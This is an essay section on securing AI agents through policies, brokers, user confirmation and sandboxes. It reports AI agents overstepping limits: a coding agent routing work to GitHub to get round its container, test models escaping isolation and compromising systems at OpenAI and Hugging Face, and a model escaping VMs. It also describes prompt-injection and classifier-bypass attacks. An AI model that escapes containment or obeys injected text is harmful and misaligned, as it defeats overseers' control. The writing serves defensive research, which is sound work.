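In October 2026, OpenAI changed Codex's approval reviewer to attribute summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues built a filter on the same principle and found that it worked as well as the gate inside a single process. The filter failed if the agent could write to the file that stored the conversation, because an attacker could insert old user messages into it. IntentCap may need a similar safeguard, since it treats whatever arrives as a user message as the user's intent.

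### Who writes the policy

AgentCap and Portico depend on policies that people write in advance. Suresh and Gao wrote theirs after reading the descriptions of the benchmark's tasks, but a developer of a general assistant could not read its tasks in advance. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write, and he notes that a bad contract grants too much or too little whatever the monitor does.

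The case for letting a model draft the policy is that users won't write formal rules for each request and developers can't anticipate every one. A model can also read requirements that exist only as prose. If it is given only the user's request, a stranger's email cannot influence the draft. Drafting can be fast, too. Veski and colleagues trained a small model to match a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?" with the permissions it needs. It searched a catalogue of more than 3,100 operations within 17 milliseconds and found the complete set for about 90% of requests. For the rest, the agent would lack at least one permission it needed.

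*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that having a model write the policies puts a model back in the trusted computing base, with no precise specification against which to prove that it writes good ones. Model-written policies can also be too strict. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o and no attack, Progent completed 68.0% of tasks and AgentCap completed 78.4%, because Progent's policies often blocked legitimate values that the model had not foreseen. Progent can revise its policy after reading tool results, which lets hostile text influence it. In Fei and colleagues' rent test, Progent added the attacker's account to its policy in 8 of 80 sessions before any compaction.

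*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes checking draft policies formally. Ideally, the user's sentence and the formal policy would entail each other, meaning that they permit exactly the same actions in every situation. For "pay the invoice Acme sent this week", a draft might permit one payment to Acme for the total on the invoice. But if Acme sent two invoices, or a corrected version of the first, the sentence leaves unclear what the agent should do. An automatic judge will therefore sometimes be wrong about whether the policy matches the sentence.

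The paper divides this into smaller research problems. One is to define the terms that the sentence leaves undefined, such as which record "Acme" refers to. Restricting the form of the policy or the request might make the comparison reliable enough to use. The translator should also have a bound on how far its policy can depart from the request, and should be able to revise the policy as the task develops. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the policy language should let a program calculate how each new rule changes the agent's total authority.

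A program can already make a more modest check by verifying that a draft policy stays within an outer limit written by a person, such as a list of payees and a spending ceiling. IntentCap and CapScope both work this way, using the user's request or the initial permissions as the limit. The drafting model then has to be trusted only within that limit. A program can also look for mistakes in the policy. Suresh and Gao's analyser checked all 28 pairs of permissions in a customer-service policy for dangerous combinations. It found none that joined sensitive data to an outside channel, but it did find that no agent could ever obtain permission to delete a customer, because two rules contradicted each other.

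### From a sentence to a click

Even a perfect policy needs a place where a program can enforce it. "Pay the invoice" describes a purpose, but an agent using a web browser produces clicks and keystrokes. A click at the same point on the screen might pay the invoice on one page and delete it on another. Security researchers call this mismatch the semantic gap.

Conventional systems enforce each rule at a layer that has the information needed to apply it. An operating system decides which files a browser may write, and the browser decides which cookies to send to which website. An agent turns a sentence into a tool call with no layers in between to enforce such rules.

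Christodorescu and colleagues describe one approach, ceLLMate, which confines browser agents by checking the requests that the browser sends to websites. For example, posting a comment on GitLab sends a request no matter how the agent clicks, so a rule can permit one such request for issue 745. The website's developers have to explain what its requests mean. Predicting which requests to permit from the user's instruction remains a research problem.

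A request to a bank's website contains an account number and an amount, which a rule can check, but not which invoice the payment is for. A broker with an operation like `pay(payee, amount, invoice)` lets rules cover more, because the model has to state the payment's purpose in a form that a program can check.

### Asking the user

Asking the user seems the natural way to settle doubtful cases, since the user knows what the request meant. In OAuth, this happens once, through an approval step between the user and the authorization service when an application obtains access (Hardt, 2024, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework*). That consent then covers every task until the access ends, including tasks that nobody had thought of at the time.

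Christodorescu and colleagues note that consent is at odds with agency, because an agent that must ask before each action saves its user little work. Users also seem to stop reading the questions, since they approve 93% of Claude Code's permission requests.

Without noticing, users can also let whoever wrote a document make a decision for them. Fei and colleagues had the user ask what a document said and later write "Please make the change it asks for". After compaction, the resulting permissions named the attacker's account or address in 55 of 80 cases. Authenticating the user's messages would not fully solve this, because the user did ask for the change.

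The content of a confirmation question matters as much as how often it appears. If the question is "Pay 1,240 euros to account DE89…?", the user probably cannot recognise the account number, and looking it up in the email only checks the attacker's number against the attacker's message. The user can answer "Pay Acme, at the account you used in October?", and the broker can fill in that comparison from its own records. If the account is new, the user can phone Acme on a number that did not come from the email.

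## How far isolation protects

The case for keeping a secret away from an untrusted component has four premises:

1. A component cannot disclose a secret it never received.
2. Every use of the secret passes a check outside the component.
3. The check expresses what the user wanted.
4. The component cannot corrupt the check.

The security policy therefore limits the damage a hijacked component can do with the secret. In the invoice example, a stranger who controls the model can trigger only the payments the broker's rules allow.

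A broker confines the model to what its policy permits, but this protects the user only if the policy permits nothing the user would mind. If the policy approved every payment, for example, the limit would still exist but might be worthless. Isolation also protects only the secret and what it unlocks, not content that the model has to read, such as mail.

### Secrets the model can work out or remember

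A component can work out a secret that nobody sent it. Suppose a broker never reveals the user's bank balance but will say whether it covers a given amount. A hijacked model can ask about 50,000 euros, then 25,000 or 75,000, and keep halving the range. A balance below 100,000 euros has 10 million possible values in whole cents, and 24 questions are enough to find it. Similarly, a check that answers only "right" or "wrong" reveals a four-digit PIN within 10,000 guesses. A long random key does not have this weakness, as long as no answer reveals part of it. For short secrets, the broker also has to limit the number of questions.

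The secret may also have been in the model's training data. If a developer once published a key by mistake and the page was used for training, the model may be able to reproduce the key even though the harness never put it in the context window. Revoking the key makes the memorised copy useless. A key created after training ended cannot be in the model, unless a company later trains the model further on the company's logs, where keys tend to accumulate.

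### A second route to the same effect

The broker checks every payment request it receives, but the model can also send email from the user's address. A hijacked model could ask the user's bookkeeper to pay the stranger's account, and the bookkeeper, who recognises the sender, might do it. The payments key would stay secret, and the payment would not go through the broker. Preventing this would require checking outgoing mail too, but the harmful message would be an ordinary sentence that a program cannot easily judge.

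An agent may find a way around its isolation even when no attacker is involved. Willison (2026) asked Claude Code to test a product that runs virtual machines, which are simulated computers inside real ones. The agent's container lacked the hardware support for this, so the agent wrote a temporary job for GitHub, whose machines had that support, and ran the tests there. Willison called this creative, and it did no harm. But the container did not limit what the agent could cause, because the agent could send code to another service to run.

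Lists of safe commands often fail in the same way. Willison describes an agent from the data company Snowflake that could run a file-reading command without approval. The shell lets a user put one command inside another, and text planted in a software project got the agent to run malware this way. Snowflake has fixed the flaw, but Willison distrusts all such lists and prefers to assume that an agent's command can do anything its process is allowed to do.

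Designers therefore need to start from each harm the user cares about, such as money leaving the account, and find everything that could cause it, including people who trust email from the user.

### Harm that the policy permits

When a user clicks "Save" in a word processor, the operating system checks whether the user may write to the file. Habitat Chronicles points out that the system cannot tell whether the user asked for that particular write. Likewise, if a hijacked model pays the landlord instead of Acme, and the amount is below the ceiling, the broker cannot tell that the user did not ask for that payment.

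The maximum loss is the sum of all the payments the policy permits. Suppose the policy has 30 approved payees, a ceiling of 2,000 euros per payment, and a limit of one payment per payee per day. A hijacked model could then pay out 60,000 euros a day. A cap of 5,000 euros a month on total payments would limit the loss to that amount. The money would go to people the user knows, so the user could probably recover some of it, and a stranger could profit only by being on the list. These protections are weaker if the list includes everyone who has ever sent an invoice.

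The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) describes a related failure, in which an agent's authority limited which part of a booking service it could call but not whose reservation it could change. Restricting access to the service could not fix this, because the agent needed that access for its job.

Asking a person to approve each action helps only if the person can see what is wrong. In 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. In *Implement EIP-7730 today* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits blames a compromised software supplier and a failure to verify signatures on a separate device, and says typical users don't have enough information to check the transactions they approve. Its *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) lists similar thefts from WazirX ($230 million) and Radiant Capital ($50 million), in which attackers also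 targeted people and procedures rather than flaws in code.

A model that checks commands can allow harmful ones and block protective ones. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which commands may run. Willison reports that the security researcher Johann Rehberger estimated that he got a malicious program past the classifier in 80% of attempts. In a few runs, Claude noticed the program and tried to stop it, but the classifier blocked the command.

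### The broker as a target

A broker may hold the keys to every service an agent uses, so a single bug can expose them all. Suppose ten tools each hold one key, and each has a 2% chance a year of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak a year is about 18%, and the average loss is 0.2 keys. If one broker with the same 2% chance holds all ten keys, the average loss is still 0.2 keys and leaks are rarer, but each leak exposes every key. Attackers also have more reason to target the broker than to target any single tool, so 2% is optimistic for the broker. It therefore has to be much harder to break into than tools that each hold their own key.

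Habitat Chronicles gives the example of Mint, a personal finance service that collected its users' passwords for banks, brokerages and credit card companies. The essay's author, judging only from management experience at other companies, supposes that Mint would have preferred not to be "a giant single point of failure" but had no practical alternative.

An attacker can reach the broker without going through the model. Rotifer's *LiteLLM Was Poisoned* describes an attack on LiteLLM, a Python library that gives programs one interface to many companies' models. Attackers stole the credentials for publishing the library and released two versions that collected users' credentials. The library had 95 million downloads a month, and more than 2,000 other packages depended on it. The usual check, which compares a download with the published file, did not detect the attack because the published file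 was itself malicious. Isolating the model would not have helped, since the malicious code ran in the trusted part of the system.

Untrusted code can also reach the trusted part through features that nobody thought of as security mechanisms. ChatGPT uses a sandboxed frame to display web pages that the model writes. According to Willison, researchers at Parameter Labs found that a mathematics library in the trusted page around the frame accepted messages from any frame. They used this and further steps to run their own code in the trusted page, where it could read a signed-in user's private data. OpenAI has fixed the vulnerability.

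Niels Provos, who introduced privilege separation in OpenSSH, is building a similar separation for agents. According to Help Net Security's *IronCurtain* (2026), a trusted process stands between the agent and its tools, and the agent never has access to credentials. The process always refuses requests that touch its own policy files or logs, so an agent cannot simply edit the rules. This design does not protect against a bug in the trusted process. Designers can limit the damage from such a bug by running a separate broker for each service and using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, but they then have more parts to maintain.

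### Can a powerful model break out?

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green assesses other people's arguments on this question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites the essay when it discusses the objection that a sufficiently able agent will find and exploit weaknesses in whatever confines it.

The objection is strong because a useful agent needs some connection to the outside, and every connection passes through software that may have bugs. Ordinary sandboxes were safe enough partly because finding such bugs took rare skill and a lot of time. A powerful model makes them much easier to find, and a developer may run thousands of copies, all of which start inside the sandbox. An agent needs only one usable bug to escape, so the defender has to fix them all. This becomes harder with each new model, even if the sandbox stays the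 same.

In August 2026, an engineer at Trail of Bits tested whether a virtual machine could contain an AI agent by asking OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from the kind the engineer normally used as a sandbox. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) reports three escapes, the first after an attempt that crashed the host computer. The engineer updated the software after each escape, and the model eventually got out through previously unreported flaws. It worked for about 12 hours with little human help. Schneier (2026) wrote "It won't work" when sharing the result in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*.

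OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models OpenAI was testing got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to have comparable abilities soon. In *Harvard Gazette*'s *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens says researchers had long called for stronger sandboxes, while some people dismissed the danger as science fiction as recently as 2025.

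Containment can also fail when the sandbox has no flaw. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green warns that email, chat and shared documents could carry instructions from one isolated agent to another, much as a computer worm spreads. The invoice assistant needs a mailbox to do its job, so its sandbox has to allow email.

### Incomplete protection

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the known failures came from applying established principles incompletely. Some requests bypassed the check, agents had more access than their tasks required, and information passed between parts that should have been separate. The paper concludes that these failures do not show that containment is inherently ineffective. But it acknowledges that complete containment is difficult to build and validate, especially if it relies on large, general-purpose services.

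Other specialists also blame weak sandboxes. Willison quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped OpenAI's sandbox too, and that people were surprised only because they assumed the sandbox was more secure than it was. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a vendor in this market, argues that many sandboxes are poorly built.

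The Trail of Bits test is better evidence for the reply. The engineer also ran the model against Firecracker, a virtual machine system designed to expose as little code as possible to attack. The model crashed the host computer again but did not escape. The engineer suspects it might have succeeded with more time. This one test of one model shows that a smaller target is harder to break out of, but not that the added difficulty is enough to prevent an escape.

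The reply would be untestable if its supporters could answer every new escape by naming a principle that the designers had neglected, so the designers have to state their claims beforehand. *The Sandboxing Manifesto* recommends treating a sandbox as a falsifiable claim, so that people have to trust a specification instead of the agent. TechRadar describes a scoring scheme from March 2026 that could help. The scheme rates seven layers of protection from 0, for no enforcement, to 4, for protection built into the system's structure. A layer scores 1 if the confined program can ignore it.

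Three kinds of result would count against the reply:

- An agent escapes from a system that outside auditors had already found to satisfy the principles, while all the system's stated assumptions held.
- Agents keep escaping from hardened systems, and the effort they need falls faster than designers can raise it.
- Systems that satisfy the principles cannot do the work that people want from agents.

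An escape from an ordinary virtual machine is not a result of the first kind, because such a machine exposes a lot of code that nobody had shown to be sound. A computer running seL4 would be a better test, since seL4's developers have published a proof and listed its assumptions. The second result is possible, but checking it would take repeated tests of the same systems against successive models.

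The objection is much more serious for an agent that writes and runs code than for the invoice assistant. A coding agent has to download, build and run software, so it can attack everything its sandbox exposes. The invoice assistant needs only a few typed operations, such as sending the broker a payee's name, an amount and an invoice number. The code that reads those three values can be short enough for a person to inspect completely, which leaves even a very capable model little to exploit there. The mail tool needs to be built with the same care.

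### What isolation costs

The most secure sandboxes suit only simple jobs. *Drill Bits*, a column in the magazine *ACM Queue*, describes a Linux sandbox in which a program can only read, write and exit. The restriction is so simple that the operating system probably enforces it correctly. The sandbox works for software that turns one input into one output, such as a compression library, but not for software that has to remember anything between runs. A program that extracts the text from Acme's invoice could run this way, but a coding agent could not.

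Stricter rules also prevent more useful work as models improve. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access was now routine. It says that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, but that the possible damage grows with access. It also says that agents have become useful enough to justify using them, provided that developers can make the products safe.

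Asking a person to approve actions is an alternative to strict rules, although users tend to stop reading the requests. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* still recommends a fresh approval for every action that breaks the sandbox's rules. It lists controls on network access and file writes as mandatory, but only recommends keeping secrets out of the agent's reach. This ranking makes sense for coding agents, since an agent that can contact any website can send out source code even if it holds no keys.

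The more thorough designs also take a lot of engineering. *Inside the lethal trifecta*, from the security company Sophos, finds no version of CaMeL ready for commercial use and no mainstream agent product that has adopted such designs. Microsoft's experimental support for labels is a partial exception. Provos describes IronCurtain as early research.

### Why capability systems stayed rare

Supporters of capabilities mainly blame existing software for the limited adoption of capability systems. Customers want their existing programs to run, and those programs expect ambient authority. Habitat Chronicles repeats Norm Hardy's joke that the last program anyone writes for a capability operating system is always a layer that imitates Unix. Most successors to KeyKOS also had too little money to have much effect, and some early capability machines had slow memory access.

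Changing how services work together is harder still, because many organisations have to change their systems at once. In 2017, Habitat Chronicles proposed that banks issue limited, revocable credentials for services like Mint. The technology existed, but the banks and services would all have had to agree on a standard and adopt it, whereas sharing a password took no coordination.

The benefits were also hard to sell. Electric Communities, the company where the E language originated, used capabilities to build virtual worlds that users could extend. The work was slow and expensive, few customers wanted the product, and the company had to change its business. Its engineers kept the programming habits and found that their code was more often correct the first time. This account is an advocate's recollection and includes no measurements.

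Critics worry about losing control, because anyone who holds a capability can pass it on. Habitat Chronicles concedes that an owner cannot tell who has access, but replies that an access control list does not show this either, since people share passwords and many assistants know their boss's. The list shows only whom to hold responsible, and a forwarder that records its use can do that too. This reply is only partly convincing, because sharing a password usually breaks a rule that an employer can enforce, whereas passing on a capability is a normal part of how the system works.

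The same pressures still apply to Deno, a program for running JavaScript that lets users specify which files and network addresses a script may reach. Willison reports that Cloudflare bought Deno in October 2026 and will support it for only one more year. Ryan Dahl, who created Deno and the older, more popular Node.js, explained that users' need for compatibility had forced Deno to behave exactly like Node, and that marginal security benefits "are not enough". Node has meanwhile added similar permissions, although it can only allow or block all network access.

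Placeholder keys have spread more easily, probably because existing programs can use them unchanged. Deno's hosted sandbox service, a project at the cloud company Fly, and sandbox servers that Willison helped release in November 2026 all support them.
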